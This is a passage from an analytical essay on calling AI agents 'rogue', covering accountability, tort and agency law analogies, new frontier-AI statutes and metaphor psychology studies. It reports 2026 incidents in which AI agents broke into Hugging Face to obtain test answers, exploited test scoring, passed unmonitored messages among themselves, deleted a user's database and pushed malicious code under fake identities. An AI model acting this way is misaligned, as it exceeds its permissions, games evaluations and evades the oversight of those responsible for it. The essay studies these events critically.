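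Ahmed, an editor at Fortune, thinks the phrase is convenient for AI companies because human responsibility "dissipates" if the public believes that agents act autonomously. He borrows the term "accountability laundering" from Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California. Crawford told a conference in Barcelona, months before the July attack, that responsibility for AI had become a shell game in which people point in turn to the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user. All four are people or companies, so responsibility can be shifted among them without an agency metaphor. But talk of a rogue model lets people also point to the model, which can't answer questions in court.

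In Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, a scholar of technology law argues that headlines about rogue agents give the impression that the companies could have done little. The title refers to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and starts what he takes for a video game about nuclear war. His parents make him switch off the game, but the military computer still has its objective. The scholar argues that software with a fixed objective will use every available means unless somebody specifies what it may not do, and that computer scientists have known this for decades.

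The argument fits the case at the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It fits the cases of Lemkin's database and OpenAI less well, because Lemkin had stated the limit and OpenAI had tried to impose one. It may also be impossible to state every limit. Schneier points out in *AIs as Modern Genies* that an ordinary request makes sense only given a vast number of conditions that nobody states, because any ordinary person would know them. The companies could certainly have done more, as OpenAI's admission about its missing monitors shows. But much of that work was enforcing limits and watching for violations, and a better list of limits would not have been enough to do it.

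Other critics object to the story people tell around the word. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained the attack on Hugging Face as the rise and fall of "agent civilizations", with a conspiracy, self-sacrifice and a coordinating agent in the role of Philip II of Macedon. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, acknowledges that one agent wrote "gut says… sacrifice", but sees no evidence that it felt anything or understood death. She prefers OpenAI's explanation that the agents were extremely persistent, communicated without authorisation and exploited the test's scoring. Her main objection is that Patel's dramatic account distracts from the warning signs that OpenAI spotted but failed to act on.

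The literary scholar Leif Weatherby makes a similar complaint about "secret" messages. In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, Weatherby (2026) accepts that some anthropomorphism is harmless, such as saying that his dog loves him. But he thinks the current fear of AI comes from a misleading way of talking that began in AI research. In the Spanish version, La Nación's *Dejemos de hablar de la IA como si fuera humana*, he describes the messages as text that some models wrote and other models read and used as prompts, which is what such models do. He says the messages seemed covert because people at OpenAI had not realised that the models could set up a message board.

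Weatherby's description is accurate and helps correct the image of whispering conspirators. But it leaves out that the people in charge weren't reading the messages, which is the most important fact for anyone responsible for the test. The word "unmonitored" would convey this without suggesting a plot.

Researchers tend to leave the companies out too. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, meaning risks to the survival of humanity. The papers mostly described AI in human-like and speculative terms, and few discussed the power of large technology companies. The search terms included "rogue AI", so the sample was bound to contain some of these descriptions. The lack of attention to companies is more informative, because someone has to build and fund any AI that might go rogue.

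### What the Associated Press advised

In August 2023, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, added a chapter on AI to its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow (Taipei Times, 2023). The AP advised journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems, and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). On 23 September 2026, it repeated the advice more bluntly on social media, writing that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand."

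People who work for AI companies objected at once, and Landymore (2026) collected their replies in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style guide should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI said that AI systems clearly think and understand. He argued that any definition of "think" is flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He said that people use mental words all the time without meaning them literally.

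All three have an employer that benefits when its products sound impressive, but their arguments deserve an answer. Rozenshtein is right that a news agency can't settle what thinking is. Ball's argument works for "think", if thinking means solving problems, but doesn't apply to "feel" or "want". Shevlin's example is the weakest of the three, because everybody knows that Optimus Prime is fictional, so no reader of a film review will expect him to explain or pay for an accident.

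The AP's practical advice holds despite all these objections, because reporters can follow it even if they believe that AI thinks. The AP asks them to report what a system does, how well it performs, who made it and whom it might affect, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026).

Anika Collier Navaroli, who wrote that column, uses a story about a young relative to show why it is foolish to talk of AI "going rogue". On a family holiday, the child connected an iPad to the hotel's Wi-Fi before anyone else had settled in. The child had learned on an earlier trip that the password was a room number and a surname. Navaroli attributes the feat to pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", and nobody would describe it as escaping containment.

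The story is a good argument against the idea that such a feat requires superhuman intelligence. It also gives readers a reason to blame the hotel, which chose a weak password. But it doesn't show that AI systems have no goals, because Navaroli has replaced a frightening agent with a charming one, a child whose goal was to play a video game.

Some critics suggest alternative wording. In 2023 ChatGPT declined a request with "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that." The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested that it should instead state that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests, according to a New York Times article that FlowingData quotes. His version correctly attributes the decision to OpenAI. The same wording would be false for behaviour that nobody designed, as in "OpenAI designed its models to attack Hugging Face."

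Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend, as a general rule, assigning agency to the people who use a system and never to the system. They admit the results can be clunky. The habit of assigning agency to systems is also hard to break. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismisses "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines, but the next sentence describes AI agents as "evading containment".

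### The apology that xAI never made

Agency metaphors caused a factual error in January 2026. People had been using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of women and underage girls. When the news agency Reuters asked xAI for comment, the company sent its stock reply to journalists, "legacy media lies". Reporters also found a post from Grok's account on X expressing deep regret for one such image. The post called it "a failure in safeguards", announced that xAI was reviewing the matter, and ended "Sincerely, Grok".

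A user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology", as James Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*. Reuters initially treated the resulting post as a statement, and other outlets adapted its story. The post had no more authority than a poem Grok might have written for another user.

Each headline that Ball reproduces is less accurate than the one before. Newsweek's described Grok as apologising, which was true only in that Grok had produced the words of an apology. CNBC's described Grok as "fixing" the lapses, although a chatbot that writes a post is not repairing anything. A line in The Guardian attributed the repairs to the company, "xAI says it is working to improve systems", but xAI had made no such statement.

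Wording was only part of the cause. Ball thinks the journalists saw what they were expecting, a statement in the usual form from an account that looked official. But an apology has to come from someone who can answer for what happened, and Grok's first-person prose made it easy to treat the chatbot as that someone. A reporter who had written "Grok generated this text when a user asked for an apology" would have noticed that it wasn't news. The writer Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines, calls such framing "a gift to tech companies", and here it let xAI appear contrite without having to say anything.

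Lawyers can make the same mistake. Ball describes a complaint against Google in which publishers cite Gemini's statement that it had been trained on the novel *The Fifth Season*. A person usually knows whether she has read a book, but a model generally can't look up its training data, so its answer is poor evidence even if correct. Lemkin's coding agent, which The Observer said had "confessed" to deleting his database, differs in one respect, because the missing database was the evidence.

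### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

If a model's makers can't predict what it will do, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made this argument in 2004, in *The responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that this is fair only if they know how the machine will behave and can control it. A machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory may follow rules that no person wrote or has ever seen. Its maker then can't predict its behaviour even in principle, so it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible. Blaming the machine isn't appropriate either. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for what they do.

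The argument's weak point is the step from "could not predict this act" to "could not have known better", because makers may be unable to foresee a particular act and still foresee acts of that kind. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares using AI agents on long tasks to strapping a motorised grass trimmer to a dog in the hope that it will clear the back garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, Newport writes, nobody laments that it has gone rogue. It was foolish to attach something dangerous to a dog because dogs are unpredictable.

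In the Hugging Face case the gap looks narrow, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to break into computers with safeguards off, and a monitoring tool had raised an alert weeks earlier. The gap would be wider if a developer had taken every reasonable precaution and a model still did harm of a kind nobody had imagined. Even then, the gap would be in blame and not necessarily in legal liability. Matthias thought liability would fail in the same way, but legislators can make someone pay for harm without proof of fault.

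People looking for a responsible human can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

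One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation had left them little practice handling. The pilots made mistakes, but much of the public discussion treated these as the whole explanation and paid less attention to a design that handed them control at such a difficult moment.

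Several people in the incidents of 2026 could play this part, including whoever misconfigured the test environments at Irregular and the OpenAI employee on call who decided in June that the tests could continue. Another is the volunteer maintainer who refused malicious code that an agent was trying to get into a public software project during the UK institute's exercise. If the fake identities had fooled him, some headline writers would surely have blamed him for being careless, even though he had not agreed to take part in any test.

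The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone are therefore opposite errors. In the first, people conclude too quickly that nobody is to blame, and in the second they blame whoever was closest to the failure. Salvaggio avoids both when he writes that OpenAI's incompetence "goes beyond some scapegoat engineer" and blames an industry that prizes speed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complicated, tightly connected systems small failures will sometimes combine in ways no one planned. On that view, the people to question are those with the authority to simplify the system or slow it down, who are seldom the operators on duty.

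### The case for taking "rogue" seriously

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, once tried to avoid anthropomorphic language because attributing intentions to models can excuse the people who build them. He changed his mind about how much this mattered after he posted about OpenAI's agents leaving notes for one another and received many scornful replies. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, where he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, he sorts the replies into three groups. Some people called the attack a marketing stunt, some said that a system without agency is nothing to worry about, and some said that the models were only repeating hacker stories from their training data.

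Newton replies that the last two arguments may be true but are irrelevant, because a company whose data is being stolen doesn't much care whether the thief is sentient or where it got the idea. He regards all three arguments as "invitations to stop thinking about AI". A correct observation about words, such as "it has no intentions", becomes a reason to ignore an event that happened regardless of how it is described.

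This is a fair reply to the people who wrote to him, but less fair to the critics who want to drop "rogue" because they take the incidents seriously. Techdirt's article is largely about researchers' calls to slow down AI development. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra, 2026) has the subtitle "But they still pose risks."

The AI researcher David Krueger goes further than Newton and defends the phrase as literally true. In a March 2026 article for Fortune, four months before the Hugging Face attack, he wrote that AI systems are "literally going rogue, disobeying instructions, and resisting shutdown". If "rogue" means only this, it describes behaviour that researchers can observe and doesn't require malice, but newspaper readers see the word without that definition.

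Bruce Schneier neither fully rejects nor adopts the word "rogue." "You could say it's going rogue, but I call it 'genial genie behavior,'" he told Northeastern's reporter, who took this as a refusal to dismiss the label. With this phrase, he keeps the part of "rogue" he finds useful, the idea of a system that pursues a goal by means its owner never wanted, and drops the hostility. "Worry about power, don't worry about technology," he then said, moving the conversation to the owners.

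Some writers who describe AI as "rogue" still blame people. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) notes that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and supplied the tools, and concludes that there were "human failures all around". The headline of a PBS interview mentions both agents "going rogue" and calls for regulation. OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, has written about how many "rogue AIs" there may already be, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026) reports. It would take experiments to find out whether readers shift blame when a sentence makes the AI system the doer.

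### Goals and responsibility are separate questions

Critics of the phrase "going rogue" often claim both that AI systems have no goals of their own and that the people who make and run them are responsible for the harm. Seth combined these claims when he said that the agents had only done what humans told them to do. The *WarGames* article also combined them, stating that only humans go rogue and that the companies could have acted. The first claim seems to support the second, as if any responsibility assigned to the machine had to be taken away from its makers.

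But the two claims are independent. The table takes responsibility in the sense of deserving blame, and has an ordinary example for each combination.

| | The keeper deserves blame | The keeper does not deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| The thing has a goal | An owner leaves the gate open and the guard dog bites a visitor | A thief breaks a good lock, takes the dog and sets it on someone |
| The thing has no goal | A neglected oil tank rusts through | A sound, well-inspected tank bursts in an earthquake that nobody expected |

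In both rows, the keeper's blame depends on what the keeper knew and which precautions were reasonable. Whether the owner should have shut the gate doesn't depend on the dog's wish to bite. Bryson's example of a program that got loose is a worm, which copies itself from machine to machine. A graduate student released it by accident in 1988, and it disabled a good part of the internet. A court convicted him without having to decide what the worm's goal was.

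Newton says that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and that they don't fully control those models. Many people find this combination hard to accept, but the claims are consistent, because a company may deserve blame for its lack of control. Newton says OpenAI left its models "essentially" unattended for days.

Critics who hold makers responsible on the grounds that their models lack goals also take an unnecessary risk. If tests showed that a model's behaviour was strongly goal-directed, their argument would fail and the companies would seem to be excused. It is more reasonable to conclude that such behaviour increases a company's responsibility. A system that looks for a way round each obstacle needs stronger precautions than one that stops at the first, and a company that knows its model does this has less excuse for leaving them out.

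## How does the law treat things that escape and agents that stray?

Courts have handled cases about leaking tanks and biting dogs for centuries, and judges have developed separate rules for them. Some rules cover things that escape from where someone kept them. Others cover animals and employees, which can leave by themselves. All these rules determine who must pay, so they concern responsibility in the sense of legal liability, and several make even a blameless keeper pay.

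### A reservoir and a shell

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, who owned a mill in Lancashire, hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. Five old mine shafts, filled with soil and rubbish, lay under the site. The weight of the water broke through them, and the water ran along disused workings into the mine of a neighbour, Thomas Fletcher, causing £937 of damage. The engineer and the contractor had apparently noticed the shafts and been careless about them, but the mill owners had not known of any weakness.

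In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, made the mill owners pay anyway. It adopted Mr Justice Blackburn's rule from the court below that anyone who brings onto his land, for his own purposes, something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth added that the owner is responsible "however careful he may have been". Blackburn allowed a few excuses, such as an act of God or the victim's own fault, and later judges added the act of a stranger. That last excuse would fit poorly if an AI model opened its own way out, because the model is not a stranger to its developer in the ordinary sense.

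Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land and illustrated the limit with two earlier cases about neighbouring mines. In the first, the owner of the upper mine dug out all his coal, water then seeped into the lower mine by itself, and the lower owner had to bear the loss. In the second, the upper owner pumped up extra water, some of which reached the lower mine, and he had to pay although he had not been negligent. Liability therefore depended on whether the upper owner had put the water there. A company that trains a model and runs it in a test can hardly compare itself to the upper owner in the first case, because it created the model and chose to run it.

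"Escape" in this rule doesn't imply a desire to get out, as it does in headlines about AI. Blackburn's examples include a neighbour's cattle, but also reservoir water, sewage and the fumes of an alkali works.

In *Read v J. Lyons & Company, Limited* (1947), the House of Lords rejected an injured worker's claim because nothing dangerous had escaped from the defendant's premises. J. Lyons ran a munitions factory for the government during the Second World War. Norah Read was working there as an inspector for the Ministry of Supply when a shell exploded, killing a man and injuring her. She did not allege negligence, but argued that a maker of explosive shells should be liable for an explosion whether it hurts people inside the factory or outside. According to the case summary *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd*, an escape must start in a place that the defendant occupies or controls and end in one "outside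 his occupation or control".

Read's case shows that a rule about containers doesn't cover harm that happens inside them. Jason Lemkin, whose coding agent deleted his database, was in her position, since the damage happened where the agent was supposed to be working. Hugging Face was more like Fletcher, because the harm came from outside.

Even so, Fletcher's rule would probably not help Hugging Face in an English court today. The rule is still law in England, but the House of Lords has narrowed it twice. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993), the Lords required the kind of damage to be foreseeable, so a tannery did not have to pay for solvent that had seeped into a water company's borehole. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a council's water pipe had leaked and washed away the ground beneath a gas pipe. The Lords held that an ordinary water pipe was not dangerous or unusual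 enough for the rule to apply. They also treated the rule as protecting rights in land, and stolen data involve no such right. Australia's High Court went further in 1994 and, by five votes to two, absorbed the rule into ordinary negligence. Many American states hold people liable without fault for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, even if the harm does not cross a property line.

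### Animals

In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something unknown frightened some horses, which broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one of them collided with a car and badly injured the driver. The trial judge had found nothing wrong with the fencing, but the House of Lords held the owners liable, by three votes to two, because they knew that frightened horses bolt.

The court was applying the Animals Act 1971, which covers England and Wales and divides animals into two groups. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a lion, is liable for the damage it does, no matter how careful the keeper was or how gentle the lion. The keeper of any other animal is liable without fault only if, roughly, the animal had a dangerous characteristic, which may show itself only in certain circumstances, and the keeper knew about it. American states generally draw a similar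 line between wild and domestic animals, though many have separate statutes for dog bites.

These rules do not require an escape. In a 1957 case, a circus elephant called Bullu was on her way to the ring with her handlers when a small dog barked at her. She went after it and knocked down a booth with two people inside. The judge accepted that Bullu was tame but held the circus liable because elephants as a species are dangerous. He did not need to decide whether she had meant to hit the booth.

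If an animal gets away, the Act treats its last keeper as its keeper until somebody else takes over. Animal law therefore holds the keeper liable even though the animal moves about and has aims of its own. Telling an English court that its lion had gone rogue would not excuse a company, because that is the event it is liable for.

To apply these rules to AI, one has to decide whether a model is more like an ordinary animal or a dangerous species. Under the rule for ordinary animals, an owner who never finds out that his dog bites is less likely to be liable than one who does. Applied to AI, that rule would reward companies that test their models less. The rule for dangerous species doesn't have this effect, because the keeper's knowledge doesn't affect liability. The choice might not matter much for the Hugging Face attack, because one of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alert in June.

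### The detour and the frolic

Employers, unlike other keepers, can sometimes avoid liability when their agents stray. In 1834 a man named Joel sued Morison, whose horse and cart had knocked him down in the City of London and broken a bone in his leg. Morison's servant was driving and had left the route of his errand to visit a friend. The judge, Baron Parke, explained that a master must answer for a servant who goes out of his way "against his master's implied commands, when driving on his master's business", but not for one who is "going on a frolic of his own". Morison had to pay because the visit was only a detour.

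Case Judgments' *Joel v Morison (1834)* contrasts this with *Storey v Ashton* (1869). After delivering his employer's goods, a driver set off in another direction on a colleague's private business instead of returning, and hit a pedestrian. The court regarded this as a new and independent journey, so the employer was not liable. No fixed distance turns a detour into a frolic, and the result depends heavily on the facts and the judge's sense of justice.

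Douglas (1929), an American law professor, compared two tests for whether an employer is liable when a worker strays from an errand. In one example, a man delivering coal goes a block out of his way to buy tobacco and injures somebody. The usual test depends on the driver's motive and how far he has strayed. Douglas also considered a "zone of risk", the area in which an employer ought to expect someone on such an errand to turn up. The employer is liable for the tobacco trip under both tests. The zone test would be easier to apply to an AI agent, because it doesn't require anyone to find out why the agent went where it did, and engineers can at least list the machines it was able to reach.

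English courts now decide whether an employer is liable by asking how closely the wrong was connected with the employee's job, and two cases about the supermarket chain Morrisons show how much discretion this test gives them. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the company liable for a petrol station employee who had abused a customer, followed him to his car and beaten him, ignoring a supervisor's order to stop. In 2020 it held the company not liable for an internal auditor who had put the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues on the internet. Newspapers would call this a leak, but the court treated it as a frolic because the auditor was pursuing a grudge against his employer.

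On OpenAI's own account, its models' attack on Hugging Face looks more like a detour than the frolic that "going rogue" suggests. The models broke in to get the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them, which in Parke's terms is driving on the master's business against his implied commands. If a court treated the models as employees, OpenAI would therefore have trouble using frolic as a defence.

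There is also a reason not to extend the frolic defence to AI at all. If an AI company could plead that its model was on a frolic, the victim would have nobody to sue. When Ashton's driver went on a frolic and hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian could still sue the driver even if the employer was not liable, though a driver usually had less money than an employer.

### What legal scholars make of AI agents

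In law, an "agent" is a person who has agreed to act on someone else's behalf and under their control, as an estate agent does. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence American courts but don't bind them, stated in 2006 that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. It called programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. In 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how a company can call a program an agent to argue that the company isn't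 liable for what the program does.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School address the opposite danger in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer intended. The main American statute against hacking, for instance, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. If a model with no intentions breaks into a computer, and the people who ran it didn't intend the break-in, perhaps nobody has violated that statute. Ayres and Balkin would close such gaps by judging conduct against objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and by holding the people who design and use the systems responsible. They argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

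Critics of the word "rogue" often argue that an AI system has no intentions and that its makers are therefore responsible. Ayres and Balkin supply the legal reasoning that connects the two claims. Their approach is more lenient than animal law, because where the standard is reasonable care, a company that met it does not pay damages, whereas the owners of the horses did.

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the legal research institute LawAI, makes the more radical proposal that AI agents become "legal actors", with duties but no rights. The aim is for AI agents to follow the law, but courts generally can't call an act illegal unless the actor has some legal status, which AI systems lack. Under the proposal, a court could find that an AI had violated the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust statute, just as it could find that a person had. This would give engineers a standard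 to build to, but an actor without rights presumably owns nothing, so someone would still have to decide which person or company pays for any harm.

Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), finds that comparing AI agents with human agents is more useful for identifying problems than for solving them. Economists and lawyers have long studied what goes wrong when one person acts for another. The agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, and may not be loyal. Kolt finds all of these problems in AI agents. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt doubts that they will work as well on systems whose decisions are hard to interpret and which act at great speed and scale. Bonuses don't motivate a model, and a supervisor who reads its log the next morning is too late to stop a harmful action.

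Gabriel Weil proposed something similar to the reservoir rule in 2024. He argued that American courts should treat the training and use of the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, so that developers pay for the harm however careful they were. He would also allow extra damages when an accident came close to something much worse, because no company could pay for a real catastrophe. However, American courts usually reserve this treatment for activities that remain very risky even with reasonable care and that few people engage in. A hacking test with the safeguards off might qualify, but a chatbot that helps with homework surely wouldn't.

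Product liability requires only a defective product, not an escape or an agent. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm that results from a lack of reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that such a regime would set back American AI and the economy. Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill for state legislatures that would treat frontier developers as the manufacturers of their models unless someone else had substantially altered them. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider, among other things, whether its control mechanisms were adequate. A model bill binds no state, however. The approach also leaves a gap, because product law developed around things that companies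 sell, and the worst of the damage at Hugging Face came from a research model.

### What the new laws call it

American legislators have begun to write rules for these events, and their definitions borrow from both container and agency metaphors. California's SB 53 already applies, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. Both laws cover "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. Congress is considering several bills but has passed none of them (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, 2026).

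| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Wording | Picture | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | "Exfiltration" of weights; "loss of control"; a model "evading the control" of its developer | Both | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first signed | Signed December 2025, since amended | "Escape" of weights; a model "autonomously engaging in behavior" | Both | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |
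| RAISE Act, as amended | Signed March 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Both | Publish safety protocols; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US Congress | Introduced July 2026, not law | A system that "pursues" an unintended goal | Agency | Be able to shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days |
| SAFE AI Act, US Congress | Discussion draft, not law | Unintended actions that models take against third parties | Agency | Meet government safety standards; pay for the harm |

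New York removed the most vivid wording from its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The original version, as quoted by Mondaq, counted the "escape" of model weights as a safety incident, as well as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amended list instead refers to unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or "exfiltration". "Exfiltration" is a better term than "escape" for a file, because somebody or something has to copy it.

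The amendment made the wording more accurate but the duty weaker. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that under the first version, an incident counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended version, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

Both state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this raises the risk of catastrophe. The clause plainly describes the model as an agent, but it excludes at least some behaviour during evaluations. It is therefore doubtful whether another attack like the Hugging Face one, which injured no one and happened during a test, would count as a critical safety incident in either state.

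Both laws define catastrophic risk to include conduct without human oversight that would be murder, assault or theft "if committed by a human". This lets legislators use the categories of criminal law without deciding whether a model can commit a crime. The duties fall entirely on the developer, who must publish and report. Neither law is meant to compensate victims. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the act, and private parties have no right to sue under it, as IRMI points out.

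The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses the agency picture most consistently. Its "loss-of-control scenario" involves a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Another clause covers a system that conceals "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitor, so Congress would be attributing intentions to software by statute. A court would have to establish what a model's goal was, which is harder than establishing where its requests went.

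The resulting duty might suit any dangerous machine. Large AI companies would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off users and shut the system down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident. Ignoring such an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Under the bill, the Secretary should also consider gentler steps, such as slowing a system down or switching to an earlier version, and weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

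The sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report on Lieu's website, quotes him on the need to shut down "rogue AI models", a phrase that does not appear in the bill. But the draft is dated 13 July, so its drafters probably did not have OpenAI's case in mind. The bill may not cover that case, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test. A lawyer could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. Kate Klonick objects that a kill switch does nothing about a company that disables its own safeguards, and her objection applies whether or not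 the bill covers OpenAI's case.

The SAFE AI Act deals with the company more directly, although its sponsors used the language of escape to introduce it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

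The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its wording describes the model as the actor, as "rogue" does, but the developer pays, much as the circus paid for Bullu. A company in Hugging Face's position could then claim compensation without proving the model's intent, and the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had intended something else.

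## Do metaphors change how people reason?

Kate Klonick argues that lawmakers choose remedies to fit the story they have heard. Psychologists were testing much the same idea long before the incidents of 2026, usually with texts about crime, illness or politics. They disagree about the results.

### A beast or a virus

The best-known experiments concern crime in the fictional city of Addison. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first ran a norming study, asking 28 people how a city should deal with a literal virus or a literal wild animal. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source, develop a vaccine and teach residents better hygiene. Those who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore predicted that readers who think of crime as a beast would want more police and prisons ("enforcement"), while readers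 who think of it as a virus would want better schools and less poverty ("reform").

They then gave 485 students a short report on Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the rest read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions contained the same crime figures. When the students wrote what Addison should do, 74% of the answers from "beast" readers favoured enforcement, compared with 56% from "virus" readers. The two people who sorted the answers did not know which version each student had read.

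The reports in a second experiment, run online, differed by one word, calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus" "ravaging the city of Addison". Among the 253 people in the analysis, 71% of "beast" readers and 54% of "virus" readers favoured enforcement. In a third experiment, people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. The two groups answered alike, so the word affected people's answers only when it described crime, not when they merely had it in mind.

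Few readers said that the metaphor had influenced them. When the researchers asked which part of the report had mattered most, only 15 of the 485 students underlined the metaphor, and in the later experiments the share never exceeded 15%. Most people pointed to the statistics. This is weak evidence that the influence was unconscious, because people who want to seem sensible will cite the murder rate even if they noticed the metaphor's effect.

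Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the wording is the only systematic explanation for the gap. But the first two experiments cannot show which metaphor produced it, because every participant read a report containing one. "Beast" may have raised support for enforcement, or "virus" may have lowered it. The third experiment gives a hint, since about 64% of its participants favoured enforcement, a figure between the two from the second. However, they were different people, and they had just been thinking about animals or diseases.

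### The argument over neighbourhood watch

People asked to invent a solution may write down the first one that comes to mind, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave people a list of policies to choose from. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42% of those who read crime described as a "beast" put an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% of those who read it described as a "virus".

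In two of these experiments, the researchers also asked people to complete the sentence "Crime is a ___ ravaging the city of Addison." Fewer than half could, even when near-synonyms were accepted. Those who had forgotten the metaphor were as likely to choose a policy that matched it as those who remembered. This is better evidence of an unnoticed influence than the underlining was, although people may have noticed the word and forgotten it a few minutes later.

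Support for enforcement also varied for reasons unrelated to the metaphor. It was 19% in the experiment that listed four policies, and 76% and 39% in the two that added a fifth, neighbourhood watch schemes, which Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted as enforcement. They attributed the difference partly to the extra policy and partly to more conservative participants. This difference was several times as large as the effect of the metaphor.

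In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added the missing comparison, a version that began "Crime is a problem". They also suspected that other phrases in the report might be strengthening the metaphor's effect. "Defense systems have weakened", for example, could describe either a sick body or a town under attack. So they wrote further versions without such phrases. The first of their four experiments had 253 Dutch participants, who read about the real city of Almere. The other three had 259, 252 and 1,026 American participants, who read about Addison.

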